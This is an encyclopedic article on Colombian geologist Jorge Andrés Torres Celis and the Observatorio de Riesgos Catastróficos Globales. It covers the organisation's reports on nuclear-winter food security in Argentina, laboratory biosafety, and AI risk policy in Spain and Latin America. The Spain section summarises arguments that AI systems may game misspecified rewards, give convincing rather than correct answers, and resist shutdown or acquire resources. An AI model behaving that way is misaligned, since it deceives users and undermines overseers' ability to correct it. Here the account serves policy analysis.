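# Jorge Andrés Torres Celis and the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales

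## Training in geology and arrival at ORCG

Jorge Andrés Torres Celis is a Colombian geologist who joined the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) as project coordinator in early 2023. ORCG is a small organisation that presses governments in Latin America and Spain to prepare for global disasters such as nuclear war, pandemics and catastrophes involving artificial intelligence. Almost all public information about Torres Celis comes from his work there. He has posted many ORCG reports, along with job advertisements and funding appeals, on the Effective Altruism Forum under the username JorgeTorresC.

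Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, then give money or choose careers accordingly. Many of them are interested in rare, very large disasters because the losses would be so great and few people work on preventing them. They use the forum to publish, argue and ask one another for funding.

*Introducing the new Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team* (Sevilla, García and colleagues, 2023) defines global catastrophic risks as events that can damage human well-being on a global scale. These include natural hazards (pandemics, supervolcanic eruptions, giant asteroids) and dangers that people create, such as nuclear war, bioterrorism and threats from new technologies. ORCG's set of infographics, *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks*, adds that the harm must be serious. Without that requirement, a worldwide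 recession would qualify. Neither definition sets a minimum number of deaths or size of loss, or requires a risk of human extinction.

ORCG calls its method science diplomacy. In its theory of change, a planning document for 2024, ORCG explains that this means connecting decision-makers with experts and writing evidence-based publications. ORCG's *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks* opens with the same description in English.

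The theory of change has five steps. First, ORCG looks for an opening to raise the subject with officials. Second, it explains the concept, which many of the people it meets do not know. Third, it turns to laws, national plans for disaster reduction and other strategies that could include its proposals. Fourth, it presses institutions to act on those documents. Finally, other countries copy what worked.

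ORCG argues for working from within the region because proposals have to fit each country's institutions and resources, officials respond to arguments in terms they recognise, and trust grows out of contacts that someone has to maintain. It adds that most organisations working on catastrophic risk are in the English-speaking world, with some in central and northern Europe, so a new one in Latin America or Spain should find opportunities that nobody has yet used. This is reasonable, but a shortage of such organisations is not enough, because a country can have few of them and also have little influence over whether a nuclear war starts or how a laboratory trains an AI system. ORCG responds by pointing to particular advantages, such as Argentina's and Uruguay's capacity to grow food after a catastrophe, or Spain's part in negotiating European AI law. It also cites an audience of 20 countries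 and some 680 million people with a common language, although that total includes Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

### Education and earlier career

Sevilla and colleagues introduced ORCG's new team on the forum on 3 March 2023, and their short paragraph on Torres Celis is the main source for his life before he joined. They describe him as a geologist who graduated from the National University of Colombia and has a master's degree in Earth sciences from UNAM, Mexico's national university. The master's degree is his only documented tie to Mexico.

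According to the same account, he had five years of experience in geosciences, in managing research projects, and in "environmental and social appropriation of knowledge", as the English text puts it. The last phrase is close to a literal translation of *apropiación social del conocimiento*, a Latin American science policy term for helping communities take up and use scientific knowledge. His interests were developing methodologies and research projects that involve several sectors. The paragraph does not include any earlier work on catastrophic risk.

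Torres Celis was one of the five people who signed the announcement, so this is close to a self-description. It is plausible but lacks dates, a thesis title and the names of employers. Five years before March 2023 would be about 2018, though it is unclear whether the five years include his time as a master's student.

UNAM Centro de Geociencias' *Estudiantes Graduados 2001* (2021) lists the people who took master's and doctoral degrees at the centre, on UNAM's Juriquilla campus, up to December 2020. Torres Celis is not on it, but this is very weak evidence against the degree, because UNAM teaches Earth sciences in other institutes too and he may have finished after the list ends. Searches have so far turned up no thesis, geoscience paper or former employer that is clearly his. Jorge Torres is a common name, and crediting him with someone else's research would be worse than leaving the gap.

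### How ORCG began

Torres Celis, Ulloa and colleagues (2023) date the organisation's start to February 2023 in *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023*. The web page for Global Challenges Foundation's *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the same month, but its wording is so close to ORCG's own that the foundation was probably repeating what ORCG had told it. February 2023 is a fair date for the staffed organisation, but the project behind it is older, and Torres Celis does not appear in the project's early history.

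ORCG began with a Spanish-language website, riesgoscatastroficosglobales.com. Jaime Sevilla and Juan García, who later became ORCG's board, designed it with Laura González of the Spanish-language effective altruism group Altruismo Eficaz and with Jaime Andrés Fernández. The organisation Ayuda Efectiva helped launch the site and paid for its upkeep. So effective altruists were involved in the project from the start, well before Torres Celis began posting on their forum.

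The site's makers meant it for anyone searching for the subject in Spanish, but they also had in mind the civil servants who manage risk for the Spanish government. *Improving the Public Management of Global Catastrophic Risks in Spain* (Sevilla, 2021) describes a project to work with those officials directly. Sevilla had planned it that year with García and Ángela María Aristizábal. They chose Spain partly because all three spoke Spanish, two were Spanish and one lived there. They also thought that people who worked on catastrophic risk had rather neglected countries other than Britain and the United States.

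Their first research was on Spain's National Civil Protection System, which protects people and property in emergencies. They interviewed the directors of six organisations within it and wrote a report on how these organisations identify and prioritise risks. They wanted partly to learn how the system worked and partly to get to know the people in it. Sevilla judged that they had done both, and he could cite a coming agreement with Madrid City Hall, which wanted help improving its risk management plans. This is the founders' own assessment, but most forum projects have less to show after a few months than a planned agreement with a city government.

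The three planned to turn next to Spain's National Security System, hold a workshop with civil servants and recruit more experts for the website's directory. They still hoped to take on Latin America in the long term, if the team grew. The forum sequence *Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* collects the project's early articles and also includes an essay contest in Spanish.

A year later Sevilla set out to expand it. On 15 December 2022 he advertised for researchers, scientific diplomats, managers and operations staff in *Join Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (Sevilla, 2022). The Madrid agreement was in place by then. He called the work in Spain a pilot and named Mexico, Colombia and Chile as the countries where he wanted similar programmes. He was also looking for a fiscal sponsor (an established body that can receive and administer grants for a project) and $733,000 to cover 2023.

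Applications were to close the following week. The managers would draw up strategic plans and oversee operations, duties close to those of the post Torres Celis held by the beginning of March. The dates also fit, so he may well have been hired in this round, but the advertisement does not mention him or show who applied. No interview or profile has turned up that explains how he heard of the job or how he first came to catastrophic risk and effective altruism.

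### The first team and its coordinator

Sevilla and colleagues describe Torres Celis's duties in one sentence: he would coordinate the team, meet objectives and manage projects. Nobody on their staff list had the title of director. Andrea Castillo Martínez, a Colombian business administrator with more than ten years' experience, was operations manager and handled recruitment, finances, logistics and events, which left Torres Celis with the projects and the people who worked on them.

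The team reported to a board of two, Sevilla and García. Sevilla was director of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and an affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. García was research manager at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Because both had jobs elsewhere, the staff presumably managed much of the daily work. Aristizábal, who had helped plan the Spanish project, was now an adviser, as was Clarissa Rios Rojas of the Cambridge centre.

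Two of his colleagues were policy transfer officers, who adapt measures that work in one place for use in another. Mónica Ulloa Ruiz, a Colombian anthropologist with a master's in the social study of science, had spent over five years on environmental and social impact studies and knew how to map the people and institutions with a stake in a decision. Daniela Tiznado, a Mexican food engineer, had worked on new food technologies and was interested in alternative proteins, which was useful background for a team about to write on famine.

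Roberto Tinoco's title was science diplomat. He was a Colombian lawyer with two master's degrees who had worked in the public sector for 11 years, in trade, foreign relations, security and defence, and had prepared executive reports for the Colombian government. His earlier career was the closest in the group to the work ORCG planned to do with officials.

Claudette Salinas Leyva, a Mexican lawyer, was a research affiliate. She studied how low- and middle-income countries can build institutions that withstand shocks, and led a task force on future generations as a consultant to the United Nations Foundation. The intern was Guillem Bas Graells, a Spanish graduate in international relations with a master's in security and technology, whose main interest was AI governance. Bas stayed at ORCG and later gave his title on the forum as AI Policy Lead.

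Four of the seven were Colombian, two Mexican and one Spanish. Judging by their biographies, the board and the advisers had long experience of catastrophic risk, while most of the staff brought skills from other fields. Torres Celis fits that pattern, since ORCG took him on to run projects and his biography covers managing research as much as geology.

He had very little time to run them, because the organisation had money for three months. Sevilla's target of $733,000 for the year is about $61,000 a month, but Sevilla and colleagues do not give the sum they had raised, only how long it would last. ORCG survived past the summer, but money stayed short enough that Torres Celis posted an emergency appeal on 30 April 2025. The appeal also appears on the forum page of Tinoco, one of its co-authors.

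ORCG's founders had three subjects in mind: food supply after a nuclear war, the detection of epidemics in Latin America, and the regulation of AI in Spain. They had money for only one, so they started with food. They were concerned about what ORCG calls an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario, in which soot or dust from a nuclear war, a supervolcano or an asteroid impact blocks the sun and harvests fail. The measures they wanted to study included growing more seaweed, moving and expanding crops, and building greenhouses quickly.

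In December, Sevilla had written about nuclear-winter safeguards in the tropical countries of Latin America. By March, the example countries were Argentina and Uruguay, neither of which had been on his list of countries for new programmes. The founders do not explain the change, but they cite a 2022 modelling study by Lili Xia and colleagues to support the claim that these two countries could feed themselves even with much less sunlight. A response plan there might also help other countries if there were surplus food to export.

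Forum readers responded at once. Haydn Belfield pointed to the same study's figures for South America and said he hoped the team would find funding. Vasco Grilo's own estimates put Argentina, Brazil and Mexico ahead of the rest of Latin America. At the end of March, he estimated how much humanity's future prospects would improve if a country fully prevented its own food shock, weighting each severity of disaster by its likelihood. He got 0.0408% for Brazil, 0.0362% for Mexico and 0.0262% for Argentina.

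Argentina, the country the team had picked, ranked third on Grilo's numbers. But Grilo estimated the value of a plan assuming it fully succeeded, whereas the founders had looked for a country where a plan had a good chance of working. Argentina could therefore still be the sensible place to start for a team with three months of funding. The team went ahead with it, and ORCG cites the resulting report under its coordinator's name, as Torres and colleagues, 2023.

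## Reports on food, disease and disaster planning

Torres Celis co-authored four ORCG reports on food, disease and disaster planning between April 2023 and January 2024. He was first of nine authors on the Argentina report, second of three on laboratory safety, fourth of eight on infectious disease in Guatemala and fifth of seven on Latin America as a whole. He also posted all four on the Effective Altruism Forum, so his page there makes his role look larger than it was.

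### Feeding Argentina without sunlight

In an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario (ASRS), the soot or dust that dims the sun also cools the surface and reduces rainfall. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia caused a mild case, which cooled the world by a degree or two and led to a food crisis in 1816, the "year without a summer". Scientists began to take the nuclear version seriously in 1982, when Paul Crutzen and John Birks described how smoke from a large nuclear war would affect the atmosphere.

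ORCG wrote *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction* (2023) with ALLFED and published it under the organisation's original name, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. The report concentrates on a very severe case in which a war puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. Temperatures would fall by 7 to 15°C, rainfall by 20 to 70% and sunlight by 15 to 80%. The world would produce 80 to 90% fewer calories, and three-quarters of humanity could starve within two years. Most of these estimates come from the study by Xia and colleagues that ORCG's founders had already cited.

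The report puts the yearly probability of a nuclear war at about 1%, of a supervolcanic eruption at 0.01% and of a giant asteroid impact at 0.0001%. The 1% includes wars that would produce far less than 150 million tonnes of soot. Michael Hinge, an economist at ALLFED, told the team that an ASRS would take hundreds or thousands of detonations, which he thought unlikely. In the smallest war that Xia and colleagues modelled, with 5 million tonnes of soot, world calorie production falls by 7%, more than any fall since the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization began keeping records.

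The team chose a country by scoring 14 Spanish-speaking ones. Argentina received 0.67, Uruguay 0.43 and Chile 0.40. Two measures of how much food a country could still produce without adapting made up 60% of the score, and Argentina had full marks on both. Political stability and government effectiveness together made up only 10%, and Argentina's marks on them were below zero. In effect, the team chose mainly on food production. Giving more weight to a government's ability to run a rationing scheme might have favored Uruguay.

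Argentina has food to spare because its people eat little of what it grows. In the team's model, current gross production is about 28,000 kilocalories per person per day, while a person needs 2,100. Most of this production goes into animal feed and biofuel. The most important measure is therefore to stop breeding animals for meat, slaughter much of the herd and let people eat the grain. The team estimates that this would free about 15,000 kilocalories per person per day. Dairy cows could live on crop residues.

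Farmers would also move cold-tolerant crops such as wheat and potatoes north towards the equator and farm more land. Simple greenhouses would expand from 6,500 hectares to about 2.3 million in two years. Paper mills and biofuel plants would make sugar from wood pulp and crop waste, while other factories grew edible microbes on methane. The government would have to ration food, secure the water supply and keep trade open. It would also buy harvests in advance so farmers could afford to plant, and explain its plan to the public early enough to prevent panic and hoarding.

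Seaweed is the weakest of the ideas. Argentina harvested more than 30,000 tonnes a year at its peak in the 1960s and 1970s and now produces almost none. Fernando Dellatorre, an Argentine seaweed researcher, told the team that growing it is straightforward but that the country lacks trained workers and equipment, especially rope. Florian Ulrich Jehn of ALLFED was more doubtful. He expected the sea to cool by 10 to 15°C and its southern part to freeze, and thought Peru would be a better place to try. The report recommends seaweed only for disasters with less than 50 million tonnes of soot, and the forum summary, *Food Security in Argentina in the event of an Abrupt Sunlight Reduction* (JorgeTorresC, Sevilla and colleagues, 2023), gives it low priority. The team still included seaweed when it modelled the 150-million-tonne case.

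According to the 2023 report, Argentina would barely feed itself in that case if it kept producing meat and biofuel as it does now. With the full set of measures, it could produce five to seven times what its population needs, and its exports could save almost 300 million people. Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues (2024) revised these results downwards in *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear*, a journal article from the same project. They estimated that Argentina could meet the needs of only 71% of its people without adaptation, but would produce three to six times what its population needs with it.

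The article kept the figure of almost 300 million people, which looks too high for exports. Its best case is 14,000 kilocalories per person per day in a country of about 46 million. That would feed roughly 300 million people including the Argentines themselves, leaving enough for about 260 million people elsewhere.

It is unclear how much Argentina needs a plan. The article reprints estimates by Xia and colleagues of deaths from hunger there. In the worst war, with no trade and with farmers raising livestock as before, 1.2 million people would die by the second year. Nobody would starve if half the animal feed went to people instead, and a hungry country would probably think of doing that without a report. In the smaller wars, nobody would starve in either case.

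The better argument for planning is that it could help feed other countries. Exports on that scale need fuel, fertiliser, ships and governments willing to trade, and Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee such cooperation. Hinge warned that some of the technologies could take seven years to produce, while the cold would arrive within about a year. That is a good reason to run pilot projects and write emergency laws now, particularly for greenhouses and factory-made food.

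The numbers are uncertain. The model assumes that food is shared equally, and the estimates for new farmland assume it would yield as much as existing farmland. Mariana Antonietta, an Argentine plant researcher who works with ALLFED, pointed out that nobody had checked the crop models with experiments that combined cold, dim light and low rainfall. Hinge thought greenhouses could triple the price of what they grew. These were frank answers from the team's partner, but five of the team's 11 interviewees belonged to ALLFED, and two of those five were co-authors of the report. More outside experts would have made the report stronger.

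The article is also the best evidence of what Torres Celis did himself. He is listed second of five authors, and a note names him, Mónica Ulloa and Juan García as the principal authors. It credits him with work on the method, validation, formal analysis, first draft, revisions and figures, and with managing the project. Morgan Rivers of ALLFED wrote the software, while García had the original idea, supervised the work and raised the money. Torres Celis therefore did research as well as coordinating it, though the project's central model came from ALLFED.

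### What happened to the Argentina report

A month after publication, a forum reader asked how the report had been received. Torres Celis replied on 31 May 2023 that people had downloaded the Spanish and English versions a combined 52 times and that the team had given three presentations. The team was waiting for comments from officials before arranging interviews with the Argentine press. He added that the general secretary of SINAGIR, Argentina's national system for managing disaster risk, was interested in including the subject in its future plans.

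The report had only 52 downloads, but it interested Silvia La Ruffa, SINAGIR's executive secretary, whom the team had interviewed. In June she wrote a foreword to it. She confirmed that the national disaster plan did not cover an ASRS, invited the team to join SINAGIR's advisory council of civil society organisations, and hoped that the report's recommendations would feed into the new plan for 2024–2030. ORCG later said that it had contributed to that plan.

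Argentina got a new government in December 2023, and the plan changed. SINAGIR's *Plan Nacional para la Reducción del Riesgo de Desastres* (2026) covers 2025–2029 instead. The Boletín Oficial, the government gazette, traces it to the first national plan, for 2018–2023. El Cronista's *Contra inundaciones, incendios y sequías* (2026) names floods, fires and droughts in its headline and reports that floods account for 60% of recorded events. ORCG may well have contributed to a draft, but La Ruffa's hopes and ORCG's own account do not show that the final plan deals with a loss of sunlight.

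The Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture summarises the report on its web page *Food security in Argentina*, a small sign of outside interest.

### Infectious disease and laboratories

Ulloa was first author of both the team's reports on biological risk. JorgeTorresC posted the report on laboratories on 22 August 2023 and the one on Guatemala a month later.

The Guatemala report proposes ways to prevent and detect emerging infectious diseases, especially those that pass from animals to people. ORCG thinks that geography and population make Central America and the Caribbean a likely place for such a disease to start. Three of the eight authors were not on ORCG's original staff list.

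Much of their advice is about getting doctors and vets to work together. They propose a joint committee, joint training, and a shared surveillance system so that health officials learn quickly of outbreaks in animals. Residents could report cases by mobile phone. They also want Guatemala to share its data with other countries, test meat for antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and protect forests, since deforestation and the wildlife trade bring people into contact with new diseases. Little of this is specific to global catastrophe, and a health ministry could adopt nearly all of it to deal with ordinary outbreaks, which probably makes it easier to propose than a plan for nuclear winter.

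The laboratory report, by Ulloa, Torres Celis and Roberto Tinoco, maps Latin American laboratories at biosafety levels 3, 3+ and 4 (the strictest), where staff handle dangerous pathogens. These laboratories help countries identify and study new diseases, but an accidental release could start an epidemic. The World Health Organization publishes a biosafety manual, and countries have their own regulations, but most of these are not written specifically for high-containment laboratories.

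The authors want health ministries to draw up such rules with biosafety experts and the laboratories themselves. The rules would define each level and set requirements for buildings, equipment and training in line with international standards. The same groups would also meet in permanent committees. The proposal is modest and would be useful even to someone who thinks a laboratory pandemic very unlikely.

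### Latin America and global catastrophic risks

ORCG brought this work together in *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, which covers Brazil and 18 Spanish-speaking countries. Torres Celis posted it on 9 January 2024. A later edition has a prologue by Ernesto Zedillo, president of Mexico from 1994 to 2000. A note gives equal credit to the first three authors, Claudette Salinas Leyva, Ulloa and Guillem Bas, so Torres Celis probably had a smaller part in the writing. However, the chapter on food relies heavily on the Argentina report.

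ORCG gives several reasons why countries in the region should care. A nuclear war between distant powers would ruin harvests everywhere. A pandemic could start in a Latin American forest or laboratory and spread worldwide. The region's countries also have influence when they act together, as they did with the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in a large, densely populated area.

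The claim that Latin America is especially exposed is weaker. Disasters affected 190 million people in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2000 and 2022, but these were events such as storms, floods and earthquakes. Only Europe and North America do better than the region on the one index of global catastrophic risk that ORCG cites. The English summary nevertheless refers to the region's "high exposure to these risks", meaning the global ones. The Spanish edition, ORCG's *América Latina y los riesgos catastróficos globales*, refers only to "alta exposición a riesgos" (high exposure to risks), which is easier to defend, so the mistake seems to have come from the translation.

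The report is more convincing on what governments leave out. In 2020, only 14 of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean had a national plan or strategy for reducing disaster risk. Of the plans ORCG reviewed, only those of Ecuador, Panama and Uruguay considered epidemics, and only briefly, even though Panama's and Uruguay's dated from after COVID-19 began. No country had a plan for feeding people in an ASRS, and none had included AI in its disaster planning.

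ORCG blames gaps in disaster planning on a lack of money and on planners' tendency to concentrate on familiar disasters, hazards inside their own borders and the next few years. Costa Rica, for example, wrote an emergency plan for cyberattacks only after an attack hit about 30 public institutions in 2022.

The main remedy is a better national risk assessment. Each country would publish its method, including how far ahead it looks and how much weight it gives to future losses. It would also consider global risks before they caused a disaster. Ministries would manage the risks in their own fields, the national disaster agency would supervise them, and an independent commission would audit the results. ORCG also wants regional agreements on disaster aid to cover global catastrophes, and countries to pay into an international fund according to their means.

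Most of this is sensible, but the division of responsibility between ministries, supervisor and auditor comes from a 2022 paper by Toby Ord and colleagues about the British government, although ORCG justifies its own existence by arguing that proposals have to fit local institutions. ORCG recommends following Uruguay, which invited outside organisations to help write its plan, but says little about whether poorer states could afford or staff such a system.

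### A critic's objections

The forum post received one comment, from a reader who had already emailed the same criticisms to ORCG. Nobody from ORCG answered in the thread, though they may have replied privately.

The reader thought ORCG's definition of global catastrophic risk was too wide even with the word "serious" in it, since it could still describe the 2008 financial crisis. He was right about the wording, and the English summary leaves out "serious", although the main text has it. ORCG could have used the stricter test it sets for biological catastrophes, which it limits to sudden, extraordinary disasters that governments and the private sector together cannot control. Applying that test to every risk would exclude most recessions. The loose definition matters little in practice, because nearly all the specific proposals are about AI, disease and lost sunlight.

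He also found no clear reason for choosing those three over war, extreme global warming or other risks that spread from one system to another. Tambora, ORCG's historical example of an ASRS, killed no more than 250,000 people by his account, while the droughts and famines linked to El Niño in 1876–79 killed 30 to 50 million. The report does say that it chose the three because scientists and politicians have generally neglected them, or at least the aspects it examines. That is a fair reason to leave out climate change. But ORCG does not compare how much attention each risk receives. By 2024 governments were already negotiating a pandemic treaty and holding summits on AI, so lost sunlight is the only one of the three that is obviously neglected.

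The complaint about old figures is correct. ORCG puts disaster losses in Latin America and the Caribbean at about $20 billion a year and cites a source from 2002. The reader noted that Brazil's confederation of municipalities estimates that Brazil alone lost about $80 billion over the past decade. The report has newer figures for people affected, so ORCG could probably have found newer ones for money too. Better numbers would not change the argument much, because these are losses from ordinary disasters.

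His most serious question was whether ORCG meant insurance against local disasters or global catastrophes. He agreed that people should buy more cover for local disasters, but warned that it can encourage them to stay in dangerous places. He doubted that any insurance system would survive a global catastrophe. ORCG does address the worry about people staying in dangerous places, since it wants premiums to reflect location and exposure, which would make those places expensive to insure.

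It has no good answer to the second. The proposed scheme would cover threats to most of humanity, with reinsurance to spread the losses and governments paying for those above a certain limit. Reinsurance works because disasters rarely strike everywhere at once, but a global catastrophe does. A payout would also be of little use in a nuclear winter if there were no food to buy. An insurance scheme could help a country through a bad earthquake or a regional epidemic, and ORCG should have limited the proposal to disasters of that size.

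The reader also said that Brazil and Mexico were missing, which together have more than half the region's people and economic output. ORCG's list of national disaster plans does include Mexico, but not Brazil, the region's largest country.

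## Work on AI risk in Spain and Latin America

Torres Celis has published on AI only with colleagues. He is the fourth of six authors on ORCG's 2023 report about Spain, after Guillem Bas, Roberto Tinoco and Jaime Sevilla and before Mónica Ulloa and Daniela Tiznado. He posted the forum summary on 15 June, and Bas's forum page shows that it lists Torres Celis first and omits Tiznado. The report's author order is more reliable, because the forum puts the poster's name first.

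He also posted a set of infographics about the report in July. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (2023) advertised an online presentation of the findings, and the event page lists only him, Tinoco and Bas as going. This shows that he publicly endorsed the team's position, though not which ideas were his. Bas, the member most interested in AI, probably did more to shape that position.

No statement by Torres Celis on AI from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. Tinoco's forum page lists nothing by him after the April 2025 funding appeal.

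### Why ORCG began with Spain

In 2023 the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and Spain had agreed to test the rules first. Its regulatory sandbox would be a supervised trial in which companies apply the new rules and officials see what works. Spanish officials would report each year to the European Commission and a new European AI board, so lessons from Spain could affect how the whole Union applied the law. Spain would also chair the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, in the second half of the year, when ORCG expected the final negotiations.

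ORCG hoped the influence would spread further through the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European rules elsewhere because the European market is too big to leave. A small team advising the Spanish government might then affect how companies built AI in California. Any of these steps could fail. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research group on AI policy, told the team that companies can comply with some kinds of rules in one jurisdiction without following them elsewhere.

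Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who had sat on Spain's AI advisory council, thought the sandbox could waste time and money by testing rules that might still change. Spain went ahead under Royal Decree 817/2023, which lets participants try out the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker Spain*. The EU has since postponed the main ones to 2027 and 2028, so Baeza-Yates had a point. Still, Spain was the obvious government to approach, because few other Spanish-speaking governments had any say over AI law that mattered abroad.

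### The survey of concrete risks

Riesgos Catastróficos Globales published *A survey of concrete risks derived from Artificial Intelligence* on 8 June 2023, a week before the report. The team reviewed the literature, then asked its own staff and four outside experts which risks European policymakers should bear in mind. The post is under Bas's name, but it also appears on JorgeTorresC's page, which includes joint posts that colleagues published, so Torres Celis was probably a co-author.

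The survey divides nine risks into two groups. In the adversarial group, the harm is caused directly by a criminal, a government or a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Any of these might break into computers, develop a biological weapon or manipulate people. The team combined accidents and misuse, which many writers separate, because the resulting threat can look much the same.

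The structural group covers harm that has no single culprit and results from the wide use of AI or its use in critical decisions. The team included unemployment, inequality, biased decisions, false information, the faulty automation of critical processes and "defective optimization", which means improving a metric at the expense of what it was supposed to measure. The team's example is a hospital that turns away very sick patients to improve its performance figures.

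The team tied each risk to modest existing evidence because it assumed officials would dismiss anything speculative. This was a sensible choice for the audience, but the resulting list doesn't show how likely or how bad each risk is. An accidental nuclear attack, for example, appears one line above the hospital's figures. When a reader suggested using forecasts to rank the risks, the team replied that ranking was outside its scope. An official could use the survey as a checklist, but would need something else to decide where to spend money.

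### What the Spain report says about AI systems

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain* (Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, 2023) keeps the same two groups but lists eight threats, because it moves defective optimisation into the discussion of automation. It also explains how an AI system could become dangerous without anyone misusing it.

Developers often train a system by rewarding it for good results, but they may reward the wrong thing. A system rewarded for making money on the stock market might manipulate the market if nobody specifies that this is forbidden. A system can also learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. If people reward a language model for answers they believe to be correct, it may learn to give convincing answers rather than correct ones.

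Either fault would matter less if people could switch the system off. The paper argues that this might be hard, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being shut down and to acquire money and computing power. Its experimental evidence is an OpenAI study in which AI hide-and-seek players learned to use blocks and ramps, although they were not directly rewarded for touching them. The players had found useful intermediate steps, but moving a block is very different from resisting shutdown, and in 2023 this part of the case rested mainly on theory.

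The evidence on misuse was stronger. Private-sector researchers had built an AI model that proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. Someone would still have to make and deliver the chemicals, but the case shows how quickly AI could do one step.

### What the authors asked Spain to do

The first of the report's nine recommendations is to identify the most powerful systems by the amount of computation used to train them. The report sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Its authors believed that only GPT-4 had passed it. Computation is a fair predictor of what a model can do, and it is hard to hide because it needs buildings and a lot of electricity. Companies would register such a model at least three months before selling it in Europe and, eventually, would report large training runs before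 starting them.

A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling computing power every nine months. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a mid-2023 model with about a twenty-fifth of the computation. The paper therefore recommends revising the threshold. Baeza-Yates raised a different objection, that AI can have serious ethical effects however much computation it uses. He was right, but the threshold was meant to catch extreme risks, and the paper included other measures for smaller systems.

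The final AI Act uses the same figure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The team had judged well what legislators might accept, but the match is not evidence that the report influenced them.

Models above the threshold would need outside audits. Auditors would check how the company is run, what the model can do and how people use it, and would look for dangerous abilities such as copying itself or resisting shutdown. They would access the model through a controlled connection so that they could not leak it. Private firms and non-profit groups would do the audits and report to AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, and the developer would pay. This gives auditors a reason to keep the developer happy, but letting AESIA choose the auditor would reduce that conflict of interest.

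The authors also wanted a network of independent specialists to attack AI systems to find their faults, a practice called red teaming. Ministries would run similar exercises to see whether AI could help someone damage power plants or other infrastructure. They also asked AESIA to specify how diligently companies must look for risks, because the draft law covered "known and foreseeable" risks without defining either word, so a careless company could plead ignorance.

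Perhaps the most practical idea is a shared database of serious incidents. Companies tend to hide their accidents to protect their reputations, so the authorities would remove their names before publishing the lessons. The database would also include risks that companies found before any harm occurred. Cybersecurity agencies already keep public lists of software flaws, so Spain would not have had to invent the method.

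The proposals on liability are harsher. The original developer would remain responsible for unacceptable uses of its system even when a customer ignored the instructions, and for harm from a copy that leaked through poor security. This would encourage companies to protect their models. It would also make it very risky to publish a powerful model for anyone to download, because the developer could not control what people did with it. The proposals do not address this drawback.

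They ask for plans to withdraw a dangerous system from the market, which has the same difficulty. A company can cut off customers who use a model over the internet, but it cannot recall copies that customers have downloaded. The last two recommendations are to extend the law to foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) and to write separate guidelines for military AI, which the Act leaves out.

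The second Spanish edition, ORCG's *Gestión de riesgos de la IA en España* (2023), has a foreword by Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist member of the European Parliament. He called the report an excellent step towards making the public aware of AI's risks. As with Silvia La Ruffa in Argentina, the team had interviewed him for the report, so his praise is more a sign of good contacts than evidence that the report persuaded someone new.

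### AI in the Latin America report

Spain could help write the AI Act, but most Latin American governments would be dealing with technology from abroad. The AI chapter of *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks* is therefore less technical. Bas was one of the report's three lead authors, so the chapter is better evidence of his views than of Torres Celis's.

ORCG repeats the warnings about malicious users and misaligned systems, and adds that AI might combine with other dangers, for example by helping someone engineer a pathogen or by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. It expects some countries in the region to suffer especially from inequality and political instability. It also suggests that Uruguay could play a relevant part in developing AI, citing investments by Microsoft and Google. This is optimistic, since a country can host a company's laboratory or data centre without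 having much influence over the company's models.

ORCG asks every government to adopt at least one national AI plan and one law, using UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as a starting point if necessary. One public body would oversee AI and pass its risk assessments to the national disaster system. Governments would then monitor the adoption of AI, beginning with public services. If a hospital system used AI to shorten waiting lists, officials would keep checking that it did not discriminate against patients. If an electricity company used AI to run the grid, they would check that it could withstand a cyberattack. Inspectors could order companies to fix or withdraw dangerous products. Governments would also track AI's effects on jobs and inequality.

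These are reasonable requests to make of countries that import AI, but they would do little about the worst dangers the chapter describes. Checking a hospital's software in Bogotá would not stop a foreign laboratory from losing control of a model. Only the final proposal, to take part in international negotiations, directly addresses that danger. ORCG can cite the Belén Communiqué of 2023 as a precedent. By ORCG's account, all the region's countries used it to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. However, such agreement is harder to get from countries that lead in a technology.

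### ORCG's later work on AI

ORCG did much more work on AI in 2024. Torres Celis posted its review of the year, ORCG (2024), with Bas and Juan García as co-authors. The review lists papers and projects without naming their authors, so it does not show which, if any, he worked on.

The team joined several working groups on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The review does not identify any wording that ORCG proposed or got accepted. In a paper for the journal *IberamIA*, the team judged the European Parliament's draft of the Act a good step but found some provisions too vague and others missing. It judged that the final version fixed many of these faults. In another paper, it reviewed 36 studies that classify AI risks, expanding on the exercise from June 2023.

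The 2023 Spain report called for stricter conditions on access to Europe's public supercomputers. In a later report, *Compute for Good*, ORCG proposed using them for safety research, tests of AI models and other work of public benefit, and for a pilot of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory.

ORCG also planned the AI Risk Explorer, a website that would give policymakers and researchers curated information on AI risk scenarios. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Risk Explorer* describes the website's aim as improving decisions on AI policy.

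The article *On the global importance of Latin America in AI governance* gave five reasons why the region could matter: it might attract companies that provide computing power, use its diplomatic tradition, experience AI's effects on society, supply technical talent and pass influential laws.

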